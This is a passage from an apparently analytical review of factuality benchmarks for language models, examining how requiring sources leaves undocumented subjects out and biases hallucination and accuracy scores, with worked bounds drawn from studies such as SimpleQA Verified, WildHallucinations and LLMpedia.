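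For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 official documentation and other authoritative publications, from which it wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It also revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or tested knowledge of a particular document instead of its topic. One removed question asked when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues give examples of removed questions but no totals. In their limitations section, they mention that all questions are in English and that many sources come from English-speaking countries, but not that the questions cover only facts found in authoritative publications.

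This omission matters for the benchmark's headline measure, the Omniscience Index, which is 100 times the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions. A refusal scores zero, so a model scores higher by refusing than by answering incorrectly. Undocumented subjects would severely test whether a model refuses when it lacks the answer. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index at launch, 4.8, with 36% of answers correct. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% correctly but gave wrong answers, rather than refusing, on 81% of the remaining questions, so its index was about −10.

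Suppose these questions represented the documented 70% of a larger population, and the models had no information about the other 30%. If they still guessed as often as they do now when they lack the answer, Claude's index would fall to about −11 and GPT-5's to about −32, and the gap would grow from 15 points to about 20. In practice, the models might decline to answer more often when they have no information at all, in which case both indexes would fall less.

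Obscure documents can have well-known subjects. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built ElephantBench from web pages that a standard filter for training data rejects as low quality. They looked for pages that disagreed about the same fact and used both versions as the answer. Their example concerns Mother Teresa, who is well known, although the disagreement about her date of birth may be little known. One page gives the date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August.

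A model wrote two wordings of a question for each of 4,127 disagreements, and 1,094 of the resulting 8,254 questions (13%) were kept. Both answers needed support in the original pages and in independent, authoritative public sources such as Wikipedia. Human reviewers then removed questions that mixed up two subjects or gave away the answer, among other faults, and the team removed duplicates. Pan and colleagues report only the overall total, so the 87% loss does not measure how often an independent source was missing.

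The results also suggest that the surviving facts are not very rare. Kimi-K3, the best of 32 models, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions, and at least one of them with nothing incorrect to 97.6%. Even among these facts, the share of complete answers was about 15 points higher when the less common version appeared on more pages (by one standard deviation). Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this is an association in one public collection of web pages, which may differ from what the models read in training, and that 1,094 questions cannot represent all rare knowledge.

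### Starting from what users ask

A benchmark that starts from users' questions comes closest to the population that most readers care about. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of four tests from Google. One, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions that models answer from memory. The builders collected questions that had interested many users and picked the least common topics among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then searched for an answer to each question, and the builders kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the results supported the answer.

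Three annotators checked every question that survived the later filters, and the builders disqualified it if the annotators found no supporting Wikipedia page. The annotators also had to call an answer "inaccurate" if they could find nothing about it online. This rule treats a lack of evidence as an error, although here it usually removed a question from the benchmark rather than lowering a model's score.

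When Gemini searched for answers, Google had a list of real users' questions and a record of which ones Wikipedia could support. The share Wikipedia could support is the coverage *c* in the bias formula, at least for questions that many people ask and that have a single short answer. Cheng and colleagues do not include this figure in their account of the procedure. Reporting such counts is feasible, since Saeed and Razniewski do so for LLMpedia. WildHallucinations, which takes its subjects from chatbot conversations, also excludes subjects that had no web page.

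The other three FACTS tests handle sources differently. In FACTS Search, models may use a search engine, but 1,556 of the 1,884 questions (83%) come from Wikipedia or Google's own database of facts. Three people also had to confirm each answer with a Google search. The test therefore measures how well a model finds available information and does not cover searches that find nothing.

FACTS Multimodal grades answers to questions about images, using a list of facts that people wrote for each image. A response must include the essential facts and must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. An extra claim that none of these can confirm or refute is not penalized. FActScore would count the same claim as an error, so the two tests take opposite extremes in how they treat claims without evidence. FACTS Grounding puts a document in the prompt and measures whether the response is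 faithful to it, so the problem of undocumented subjects does not arise. The overall FACTS score is the unweighted average of four tests that measure quite different things. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall score in the paper, at 68.8.

Developers also report error rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI found incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases for GPT-5.2 Thinking, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The prompts imitated real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access checked the answers. Because writing such prompts doesn't require a source, they can include subjects that can't be looked up, such as a village doctor.

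Missing sources also affect grading. If a grader flags only the claims that the web contradicts, an invented career for the doctor passes as correct. In the human check by Song and colleagues, far more claims were inconclusive than contradicted, so how a grader treats inconclusive claims can matter much more than the difference between two versions of a model. If a grader had passed only 4% of GPT-5.2's claims without evidence, the model's true error rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 4.8%.

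System cards mostly serve to compare a model with its predecessors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat every earlier Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. Like the ranking of models X and Y, this ranking may not hold on subjects that can't be looked up.

### A filter based on publishers' crawling rules

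Haas and colleagues give the fullest record of exclusions. They list how many questions remained after each step from SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified and how Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on them (the score is SimpleQA's harmonic mean):

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
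| Respect publishers' crawling rules | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve or remove conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The first two cuts mainly removed repetition. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, for example.

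The fourth row does depend on publishers' crawling rules. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to set rules for automated crawlers, including rules that keep pages out of AI training. Haas and colleagues removed questions whose reference pages belonged to publishers that had adopted such controls for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, explaining that the answer to a niche question may exist on only a few websites. The filter removed 809 questions, or 30% of those remaining. All of them had satisfied SimpleQA's two-website rule, so the same subject could count as documented in one version of the benchmark and not in the next.

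The effect on the score was small. If the score is roughly a simple average, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 53% on the removed questions and 55% on those kept. Samples of this size often differ by 2 points by chance. The comparison has relatively few confounds because this step, unlike several others, did not also select for difficulty.

This is not evidence that source-selection bias is small in general. The removed questions all had sources on at least two websites, and a model could have been trained on those pages before the publishers changed their rules, or on other pages with the same facts. The comparison also covers only one model, from the same company as the benchmark.

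Conflicting sources had a larger effect. Haas and colleagues dropped 145 questions whose sources they could not reconcile and corrected some of the stored answers. Gemini's score rose by 2.5 points, though an unknown part of this rise came from the corrections.

Haas and colleagues give 18% of the questions in their finished set to politics, 16% to science and technology and 15% to art. Balancing topics this way prevents one subject area from dominating the score, but it still leaves out undocumented subjects, because every topic contains only questions with sources.

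### The exclusion practices side by side

The table follows each team's own description of how it built its test.

| Benchmark | What a candidate needed | Number dropped | How the builders present the restriction | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, Min and colleagues | An entry in Wikidata and a Wikipedia page | Not given | As a reason to choose biographies, which Wikipedia covers well | Checked for missing facts (3 of 30 confirmed elsewhere), not for missing people |
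| SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues | Sources from two websites and matching answers from two trainers | Not given | As quality control; the stated limitation is the short-answer format | Not estimated |
| SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues | A place in SimpleQA and sources whose publishers had not adopted AI crawling controls | 809 at the crawling step; 3,326 in all | As a step in cleaning the data | 54.4% to 55.0% at the crawling step, for one model |
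| *KGHaluBench* | A Wikidata entry with three usable facts and complete popularity statistics | Not given | As a limitation | Not estimated |
| ElephantBench, Pan and colleagues | Two conflicting answers, each with support in the original pages and in an independent authoritative source | 7,160 of 8,254, for all reasons together | As quality control; the limitations mention the breadth of rare knowledge | Not estimated |
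| AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues | A fact in an authoritative publication | Not given | As a sign of usefulness; the limitations mention English-language sources | Not estimated |
| FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues | Interest from many users and an answer in Wikipedia | Not given | As a design requirement | Not estimated |

### Filters for difficulty can pull the score down

Most of the builders also selected hard questions, which lowers scores, so the table doesn't show that all these scores are too high. SimpleQA's trainers could proceed with a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Cheng and colleagues kept a question for FACTS Parametric only if none of five open-weight models had answered it correctly. In its last step, SimpleQA Verified removed 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's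 score by nearly 3 points, more than handling conflicting sources had raised it.

The example of 100 people shows how strong this effect can be. The model was right about 63 of the 70 documented people and about 81 of all 100. Suppose a builder keeps the 7 documented people the model got wrong and only 7 of the 63 it got right. The model then scores 50% on the test, about 31 points below its accuracy on everyone, even though the builder left out every undocumented person.

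The absolute score on a test like this is a poor guide to accuracy on everyday questions, which could be higher or lower. Leaving out undocumented subjects can still distort comparisons between models. It also matters if someone describes the test as covering the hardest questions, because the test contains only hard questions with published answers. The effect of leaving out undocumented people is easier to predict for FActScore because it had no difficulty filter.

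### What the builders' reasons justify

Benchmarks require a source mainly because nobody can mark an answer without knowing the right one. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* similarly presents its restriction to short questions as a loss of scope that makes factuality easier to measure. This reasoning justifies leaving out subjects without a source, such as the village doctor, but not calling the result "a holistic measure of factuality", as Cheng and colleagues describe the FACTS suite. It also doesn't explain why so few benchmark builders record how many candidates they rejected for lack of a source, since counting them requires no answer key.

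Benchmark builders also want a model to get the same score each time it is tested. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found that the scores barely changed. Stored answers help keep scores stable, and without that stability small differences between models would be impossible to detect. But stable scores can still be biased.

The strict rules also aim to prevent wrong answer keys, and they clearly help. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. Errors at that rate limit how precisely anyone can compare very strong models, and a looser rule for sources would probably introduce more of them.

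The increase could still be worth accepting. In the example of 100 people, coverage of 70% and an accuracy gap of 30 points produce a bias of 9 points. Suppose a looser rule raised coverage to 85% and doubled the share of faulty questions from 3% to 6%. If the gap stayed at 30 points, the bias would fall by 4.5 points, while the additional faulty questions could shift the score by at most 3. If the gap were 10 points, the bias would fall by only 1.5 points, and the strict rule might be better. A builder who has not measured the gap cannot tell which case applies.

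Jackson and colleagues add that published facts are likely to be useful, because somebody thought them worth publishing. This is plausible for the professional fields in their benchmark, where a lawyer or programmer often needs what an official document contains. It is less plausible for facts about local or personal matters, which can be very useful to the people who ask about them even if no publisher is interested.

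Cheng and colleagues draw their subjects only from Wikipedia because they want to test whether models can recall what they have read, and nearly all developers are thought to train on Wikipedia. If a model fails a question, the likely cause is therefore poor recall rather than a gap in its training data. This test requires excluding undocumented subjects, but the exclusion also makes the score a poor guide to how often a model invents an answer when it has read nothing on the subject.

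## Accuracy on well documented and poorly documented subjects compared

The size of the bias depends on *A*₁ − *A*₀, the gap between accuracy on documented and undocumented subjects, but ordinary benchmarks never measure *A*₀. Researchers have instead compared accuracy on subjects with a lot of text about them and subjects with little. Models usually do worse on subjects with less text. GPT-5 scored 14 to 25 points lower on them in a 2026 study, although GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern in another. Every subject in these comparisons had at least one document, because otherwise nobody could have graded the answers.

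### Subjects that chatbot users mentioned

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compares subjects that have a Wikipedia page with subjects that don't. The subjects came from one million real conversations between users and chatbots. GPT-3.5 picked out the proper nouns in English messages, and GPT-4o checked them and removed names with several meanings. The final list had about 7,900 subjects, including Nigeria and a driving school, and 52% had no Wikipedia page.

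Fifteen models were each asked for a paragraph about every subject, which gave 118,785 answers. A checker compared the claims with web pages from Google's top ten results, about six pages per subject. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues report each model's average supported rate over the subjects it agreed to describe. They also report a strict score, which gives an answer 1 if the evidence supports every claim and 0 if it doesn't or if the model refuses.

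All eight models had lower strict scores on subjects without a Wikipedia page than on subjects with one, including Command R and Command R+, which searched the web before answering. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops. The paper charts the drops without giving their sizes in the text.

Even exact sizes would not give *A*₁ − *A*₀ directly, because the strict score magnifies small differences. If a model writes 25 claims per answer and errors are independent, all 25 claims will be supported 47% of the time when the supported rate is 97%, but only 28% of the time when it is 95%. A model that sensibly refuses to describe obscure subjects will also show a drop.

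Part of the drop could come from grading errors. The researchers reviewed claims that the checker had marked unsupported and found that 19% to 27% were not real mistakes, depending on the model. They do not say whether this happened more often for subjects without a Wikipedia page, where the evidence is probably thinner.

The two groups of subjects also differ in age. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues observe that Wikipedia covers newer and more niche subjects less well. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it could contain nothing about a podcast that started in 2022, however many web pages described it.

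The researchers removed every subject that had no usable web page left after cleaning, and they do not say how many there were. The cleaning discarded paywalled pages and all pages from platforms that prompt visitors to log in, such as Facebook, LinkedIn and Reddit. For example, a village doctor whose only online presence was a Facebook page would have been removed.

Web search narrowed the accuracy gap between common and rare subjects but did not eliminate it. The researchers estimated how rare a subject was from how unexpected its name was to a small language model. Models without search were much less accurate on subjects with rarer names, while the accuracy of models with search fell less. To study the remaining unsupported claims, the researchers examined 119 of them from Command R and Command R+. In 44% of cases the model had found the right text but misreported it, and in only 4% it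 had retrieved irrelevant text. Most of the rest were checker errors or contradictions between web pages. The low share of failed searches is weak evidence about undocumented subjects, since every subject in the dataset had a page to find.

### Refusals also select subjects

*WildHallucinations* contains a second case of selection, this time by the models. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest supported rate of all 15 models, but it refused to describe more than a quarter of the subjects. The researchers therefore recalculated the scores of the top five models on 5,891 subjects that all five had described:

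| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of subjects described | 72.6% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Supported rate, all subjects the model described | 93.4% | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Supported rate, the 5,891 shared subjects | 93.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

On the shared subjects GPT-4o leads Claude 3 Haiku by 1.4 points, and GPT-3.5, which had been 4.6 points behind, draws level. Claude 3 Haiku's own score hardly moves, because the shared subjects are nearly all the ones it described. (The published counts don't quite agree, since 72.6% of 7,900 is slightly less than 5,891.)

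These figures also imply that GPT-4o's supported rate was roughly 83% on the other subjects it described, each of which at least one of the other four models refused. That is about 12 points below its rate on the shared subjects, so the subjects that some models refuse are also harder for a model that answers.

### Popular and obscure subjects

Most other studies sort subjects by popularity. The usual references are two papers from 2023, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal and colleagues, and *When Not to Trust Language Models*, by Mallen and colleagues. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often subjects appeared in a training corpus and matched the counts to questions from two existing quizzes. Mallen and colleagues introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions with Wikipedia page views for each subject. Both papers found that models are much more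 accurate on popular subjects, as FActScore did for biographies. The gap can be very large in small models. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), LLaMA-3-8B recalled the right fact for 5% of the least-viewed subjects and 52% of the most-viewed.

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, repeated the comparison with GPT-5 and two small open models. They asked for descriptions of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, which they had sorted into three groups by page views. The table shows the share of claims in the English answers that the subject's own Wikipedia page supported:

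| | Most popular | Middle | Least popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5, car models | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B, rivers | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B, disasters | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B, car models | 53% | 48% | 32% |

As with FActScore, short articles on obscure subjects could explain part of the gap, so Braslavski and colleagues gave the checker more Wikipedia pages. GPT-5's gap on rivers shrank from 24 points to 13, but mostly because its score on popular rivers fell from 74% to 66%. Extra evidence should not make correct claims look wrong, but the checker read only the five best-matching paragraphs for each claim, so text from less relevant pages probably displaced useful paragraphs. The smaller gap is not clearly the better estimate.

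A separate test avoids the problem of short articles by comparing the river lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata. Llama-3-8B's average error rose from 7% of the true length for the most popular rivers to 63% for the least popular. GPT-5's rose from 10% to 17%, though it was only 4% in the middle group. Popular rivers tend to be longer, so the same error in kilometres is a smaller percentage of their length, but the typical error in kilometres also grew, from 51 to 99 for GPT-5. Wikidata contains mistakes (it gave the Chicago River a length of 1.6 miles where Wikipedia had 156). Still, the test suggests that models really are less accurate about obscure rivers.

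Unlike most benchmark builders, Braslavski and colleagues published the number of candidates at each step. Wikidata listed 426,449 rivers. Of these, 40,914 had an English Wikipedia page, and 17,783 had one that editors had not marked as too short. Coverage was therefore about 4% for rivers, compared with about 50% for disasters and car models. The researchers suspect that most of the rivers came from a bulk import of another database, so users probably ask about few of them. Coverage measured over users' questions would be much higher.

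Giordano and Razniewski found an exception to the usual pattern. They sorted subjects by the number of statements in their Wikidata entries and measured the share of claims that their evidence supported:

| | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |

GPT-5.4 did best on the least popular subjects, probably in part because it attempted more on the popular ones. Its answers covered 47% of the facts in the reference documents for the popular subjects and 34% for the least popular. GPT-4o's biographies likewise became less precise as they grew longer. The prompt also told models to return an empty list for a subject they did not know, which adds no claims to the supported rate. Even the least popular subjects had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000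 characters, so the result does not show that GPT-5.4 would do well on subjects with no article.

### Why obscure facts are hard

A model may get an obscure fact wrong because it never learned the fact or because it fails to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate these causes. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave models the text that comes just before each fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model could then supply it, and as known only if the model could reliably answer all four ordinary questions they asked about it.

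GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, and the rate was only a few points higher for the most popular facts than for the rarest. But without step-by-step reasoning, these models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts, and the gap in recall between popular and rare facts often exceeded 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

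Popularity may therefore not be a reliable guide to *A*₀. If models make errors about obscure Wikipedia subjects mainly because they fail to recall what they learned, better reasoning can reduce those errors, but it cannot supply facts about a village doctor who appears in no training text. As models improve, the accuracy gap between popular and obscure documented subjects could shrink while accuracy on undocumented subjects stays the same.

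Tests of memory also leave out the many current products that search the web. Calderon and colleagues gave the models no tools, and the search models in *WildHallucinations* date from 2024, so neither study measures the accuracy gap between well and poorly documented subjects for a current model with search.

### Training text and answer keys from the same encyclopedia

The link between documentation and accuracy is easiest to see when one encyclopedia supplies both the training text and the answer key. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, measured this overlap for SimpleQA Verified. They looked for the source of each of its 1,000 questions in FineWiki, a training corpus of about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles:

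| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Source article in FineWiki, and the article contains the answer | 555 |
| Source article in FineWiki, but the answer is not verifiably there | 221 |
| No source article in FineWiki | 224 |

The source articles for 77.6% of the questions are in this corpus, and a model trained on it has the answers to more than half the test in its training data. The overlap with a full training set is probably larger, because developers also train on other websites. Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the three groups, so their results do not show directly whether models do better on questions whose answers are in the corpus.

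Their main experiment gives stronger evidence. They further trained two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on text that another model had written from FineWiki articles. The new method lists the facts in an article, then writes passages about each one. After this training, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 4.0% to 6.2% for the smaller model and from 5.8% to 9.1% for the larger. On PopQA, the larger model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 37.2%.

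Extra training alone does not explain the gains. Two older ways of rewriting the same articles, with the same amount of training, raised the smaller model only to about 4.2% on SimpleQA Verified. For articles with at least 100 facts, the older methods' text included 61.2% and 66.5% of the facts, compared with 82.5% for the new method. The methods also differ in style, but the results support the idea that stating a fact more often in training makes a model more likely to get it right. The final scores are still low given how many answers are in the corpus, so one article is far from a guarantee that a model will know its contents.

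Like web search, heavier training on Wikipedia could therefore raise a benchmark score without improving the model on subjects that Wikipedia lacks. If 70% of subjects are documented, a gain of 8 points on those subjects (the larger model's gain on PopQA) and none on the rest would raise accuracy over all subjects by only 5.6 points.

### Languages with little text online

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found that the hallucination rate in a language did not correlate with the language's share of web text or the size of its Wikipedia. If a shortage of text caused errors, the rate might be expected to be higher in languages with less text online. The study asked 11 open models, each with at most 9 billion parameters, 51,133 questions in 30 languages and estimated the share of words in their answers that were hallucinated. The rate was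 lowest in Sindhi, at 5.8%, although the Sindhi Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and highest in Hebrew, at 16.8%. Answers were longer in languages with more text, so they contained more errors in total but not more per word.

This is a counterexample to the simple claim that less text means more errors, but it is weaker evidence about undocumented subjects. GPT-4 wrote every question from a Wikipedia article in the language concerned, and the researchers used only articles with at least 2,000 characters and a history of substantial editing. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that pass this filter may well be about famous subjects, which a model can know from English text. The filter could then hide the effect the study was meant to detect.

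The measurements are also less certain for smaller languages. A trained detector flagged suspected errors, and the researchers adjusted its counts for missed errors and false alarms. They had human labels for this correction in only five languages, all with plenty of text. For the other 25, including Sindhi, they relied on errors that GPT-4 had inserted on purpose. The two kinds of label gave similar rankings in the five languages that had both (a correlation of 0.83), but nobody has checked this for Sindhi.

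Other studies do find a language gap. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, compared generated biographies in 19 languages with Wikipedia and found that hallucination rates differed between languages, especially between those with a lot of text and those with little. Braslavski and colleagues found that GPT-5's supported rate was 17 to 26 points lower in Chinese than in English, depending on the type of subject. Grading probably explains part of this gap. On a set of translated claims, their Chinese checker gave a supported rate about 8 points lower than human judges did, and Chinese Wikipedia offers less evidence.

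### From obscure subjects to undocumented ones

Apart from the training experiment by Wang and colleagues, these comparisons are observational. Subjects with a Wikipedia page also differ from those without one in age, topic and fame. An evaluator can compare subjects of the same age and topic, but fame is harder to separate from documentation because people write more about famous subjects.

The usual measures of fame also don't agree with one another. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared the page views of 35,868 subjects' Wikipedia articles with the number of times each subject's name appears in a sample of Wikipedia text. The correlation was only 0.34. A study that sorts subjects by page views is therefore a poor test of how accuracy changes as the amount of text about a subject falls.

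The larger problem is that the comparisons leave out subjects with no documentation at all. In Saeed and Razniewski's collection, 28.2% of the subjects without a Wikipedia page also had no usable evidence elsewhere on the web.

A trend among documented subjects can narrow the bounds on overall accuracy if the evaluator assumes that accuracy never rises as documentation falls. GPT-5's supported rate averaged 67% over the sampled car models, but half of Wikidata's car models had no adequate Wikipedia page. If supported rates are read as accuracy and nothing is assumed about that half, GPT-5's accuracy on all car models could be anywhere from 33% to 84%. Its supported rate on the least popular car models was 63%. The assumption makes that a ceiling for the half without adequate pages, which lowers the top of the range to 65% but leaves the bottom at 33%. GPT-5.4's results suggest that the assumption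 can fail.

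## Audits of knowledge bases and encyclopedias written from a model's memory

Comparisons of popular and obscure subjects usually start from an existing list, such as Wikipedia's pages or Wikidata's entries. Researchers can instead have the model name the subjects and write about each one from memory, then draw a random sample of the results before looking for evidence. Many of the sampled subjects have no Wikipedia page. Because the researchers sample before they search, they can count the subjects that have no usable source.

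### Letting the model choose the subjects

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, started from a single name and asked a model about whatever else it mentioned. Two later projects, GPTKB and LLMpedia, extended the method to millions of subjects:

1. The researchers choose a starting subject. Both projects use Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who described a forerunner of hypertext in 1945.
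2. The model writes what it knows about Bush without searching the web.
3. A program picks out the names in the answer, such as MIT, and removes duplicates.
4. The model writes about each new name, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.
5. The researchers check a random sample of what the model wrote.

The choice of starting subject should hardly matter, because well-known subjects are densely linked. Hu and colleagues, who created GPTKB, started from Vannevar Bush and reached Alan Turing after two links and Kyoto after three. GPTKB stores what the model writes as *triples*, short statements made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). In LLMpedia, by Saeed and Razniewski, the model writes full encyclopedia articles.

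This method still selects subjects, but by what the model remembers rather than by which documents are available. A village doctor whom no web page mentions will almost certainly not come up, because his name was not in the model's training data. LLMpedia also has the model judge whether each new name deserves its own encyclopedia article, and drops those it rejects. Every remaining subject counts equally, however often users ask about it, so the results describe the model's own encyclopedia rather than what people ask about.

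The list can also include subjects that don't exist. In the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues found made-up fictional characters such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". Saeed and Razniewski warn that a page in LLMpedia is not evidence that its subject is real.

The projects differ in whether the model can decline. The prompt for the first GPTKB told the model to return an empty list for any subject it didn't know. GPT-4o-mini returned something for only 2.9 million of 5.8 million names, although some of the others were not proper names, which also called for an empty list. LLMpedia's prompt doesn't include this option. It calls for an article of about 716 words by default, with 15 to 30 links even for a lesser-known subject. A model that can recall only two facts about a subject still has to fill the article, so this prompt may well encourage invention.

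### How LLMpedia checks a claim

GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote about 1 million LLMpedia articles. Saeed and Razniewski sampled 1,000 of them at random and drew further samples at each link distance from Bush. GPT-4.1-nano, an even smaller model, extracted up to 10 claims from each sampled article and judged them. Each article is several hundred words long, so 10 claims cover only part of it, and the claims the judge picks may not be typical.

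The judge checks the claims against the subject's Wikipedia article, if there is one, and against web pages found by searching for the subject's name alone, so that the model's article cannot influence which evidence turns up. The web search excludes Wikipedia, social media and shops. The program fetches pages only from sites with a quality score of at least 60. A list gives scores for 133 domains, from 100 for Britannica downwards. Unlisted .edu, .gov and .org sites get 70, and all other unlisted sites get 35. If a local newspaper with a .com address had profiled the village doctor, he would probably still count as undocumented.

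The judge marks each claim as supported, refuted or unsettled, and its instructions forbid marking a claim as refuted when the evidence doesn't address it. For example, of 10 claims in an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported 4 and left 6 unsettled, which gives the article a supported rate of 40% and a settled precision of 100%. The web pages then supported 5 of the 6 unsettled claims.

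Saeed and Razniewski validated the judge against human annotations. This check can show that the judge reads the evidence correctly, but it cannot show whether claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes are true.

The *Factuality Evaluation* page on LLMpedia's website lists 2,010 subjects and 20,092 claims across all the samples, with many of the claims checked against both kinds of evidence. The judge returned 17,224 verdicts of supported, 15,390 of unsettled and only 254 of refuted.

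### What the LLMpedia audit found

Of the 1,000 random subjects, 567 had a Wikipedia page and 779 had usable web evidence. Of the 433 without a Wikipedia page, 311 had usable web evidence and 122 did not.

| Evidence | Subjects checked | Supported | Refuted | Unsettled | Settled precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 97.1% |
| Web pages | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 97.7% |
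| Web pages, subjects without a Wikipedia page | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% | 98.3% |

These are averages over articles, so the settled precision differs slightly from what the other columns would give.

The supported rate is about 11 points lower for subjects outside Wikipedia (57.6%) than for subjects in it (68.4%), but the two figures are based on different evidence. The web row allows a fairer comparison because it also includes 468 subjects with a Wikipedia page. Their supported rate on web evidence is about 56%, slightly below the 57.6% for subjects without a page. Among subjects with usable web evidence, having a Wikipedia page made no visible difference, so the 11-point gap seems to come from the difference in evidence. The comparison excludes the 122 subjects with no evidence of either kind.

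The supported rate fell steeply with distance from the starting subject:

| Links from Vannevar Bush | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The verdicts in this table cover only subjects with a Wikipedia page. Distance from Bush is a rough measure of obscurity. The first row describes a small group, since only 58 subjects are one link away. About 96% of all subjects are at least four links away, so the random sample is mostly distant subjects.

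Saeed and Razniewski also had GPT-5-mini write about 1,000 of the most-edited topics on Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the resulting claims, compared with 68.4% for the random subjects that have a page. As with FActScore, Wikipedia's longer articles on the famous subjects probably explain part of the 17.6-point difference.

Two other models, DeepSeek and Llama-3.3-70B, started from Bush as well and wrote about 120,000 articles each. When Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects of each model, only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared on all three lists. A comparison of each model on its own list would therefore mix differences in accuracy with differences in subject matter, so Saeed and Razniewski also compared the models on subjects they shared:

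| Supported rate | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects that all three models wrote about | 88.6% | 85.8% | 79.1% |
| Subjects from the model's own list | 78.6% | 77.6% | 64.5% |

The first version of the LLMpedia paper reported different figures for GPT-5-mini, with a supported rate of 74.7% for random subjects with a Wikipedia page and 63.2% for subjects outside Wikipedia. The refuted rates changed much more between versions, falling from 9.8% to 1.2% for the first group and from 11.9% to 0.6% for the second.

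### Bounds for the 1,000 subjects

LLMpedia publishes everything needed to calculate bounds on accuracy. On web evidence, the lower bound counts every unsettled claim as false, along with every claim about the 221 subjects without usable evidence:

> Lower bound = 0.779 × 56.5% = 44.0%

The upper bound counts all of those claims as true:

> Upper bound = 100% − 0.779 × 0.7% = 99.5%

The reported settled precision of 97.7% is near the top of this range, so it could be too high by almost 54 points but too low by less than 2. This calculation treats the judge's verdicts as correct and ignores sampling error.

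Combining verdicts based on Wikipedia for the 567 subjects that have a page with web verdicts for 311 others narrows the range to between 56.7% and 99.1%. The 122 subjects with no evidence account for about 12 of the 42 percentage points between the bounds. The other 30 come from unsettled claims about subjects that have evidence, so finding a document for every subject would still leave most of the uncertainty unless the documents also covered more of the claims.

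The bounds on accuracy widen quickly with distance from Bush. Based on Wikipedia's evidence, accuracy is between 94% and 98% at one link and between 29% and 99.5% at six. The supported rate falls from 94.0% to 56.0%, but this understates how much less is known about distant subjects because it excludes the half with no Wikipedia page.

Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their results are biased towards well-documented subjects because they leave out the 28.2% of non-Wikipedia subjects without usable web evidence. In the first version of the paper, they called this a source-selection bias. The supported rate for subjects outside Wikipedia is 57.6%, but accuracy could be as low as 41.4% if every claim about the excluded subjects were false.

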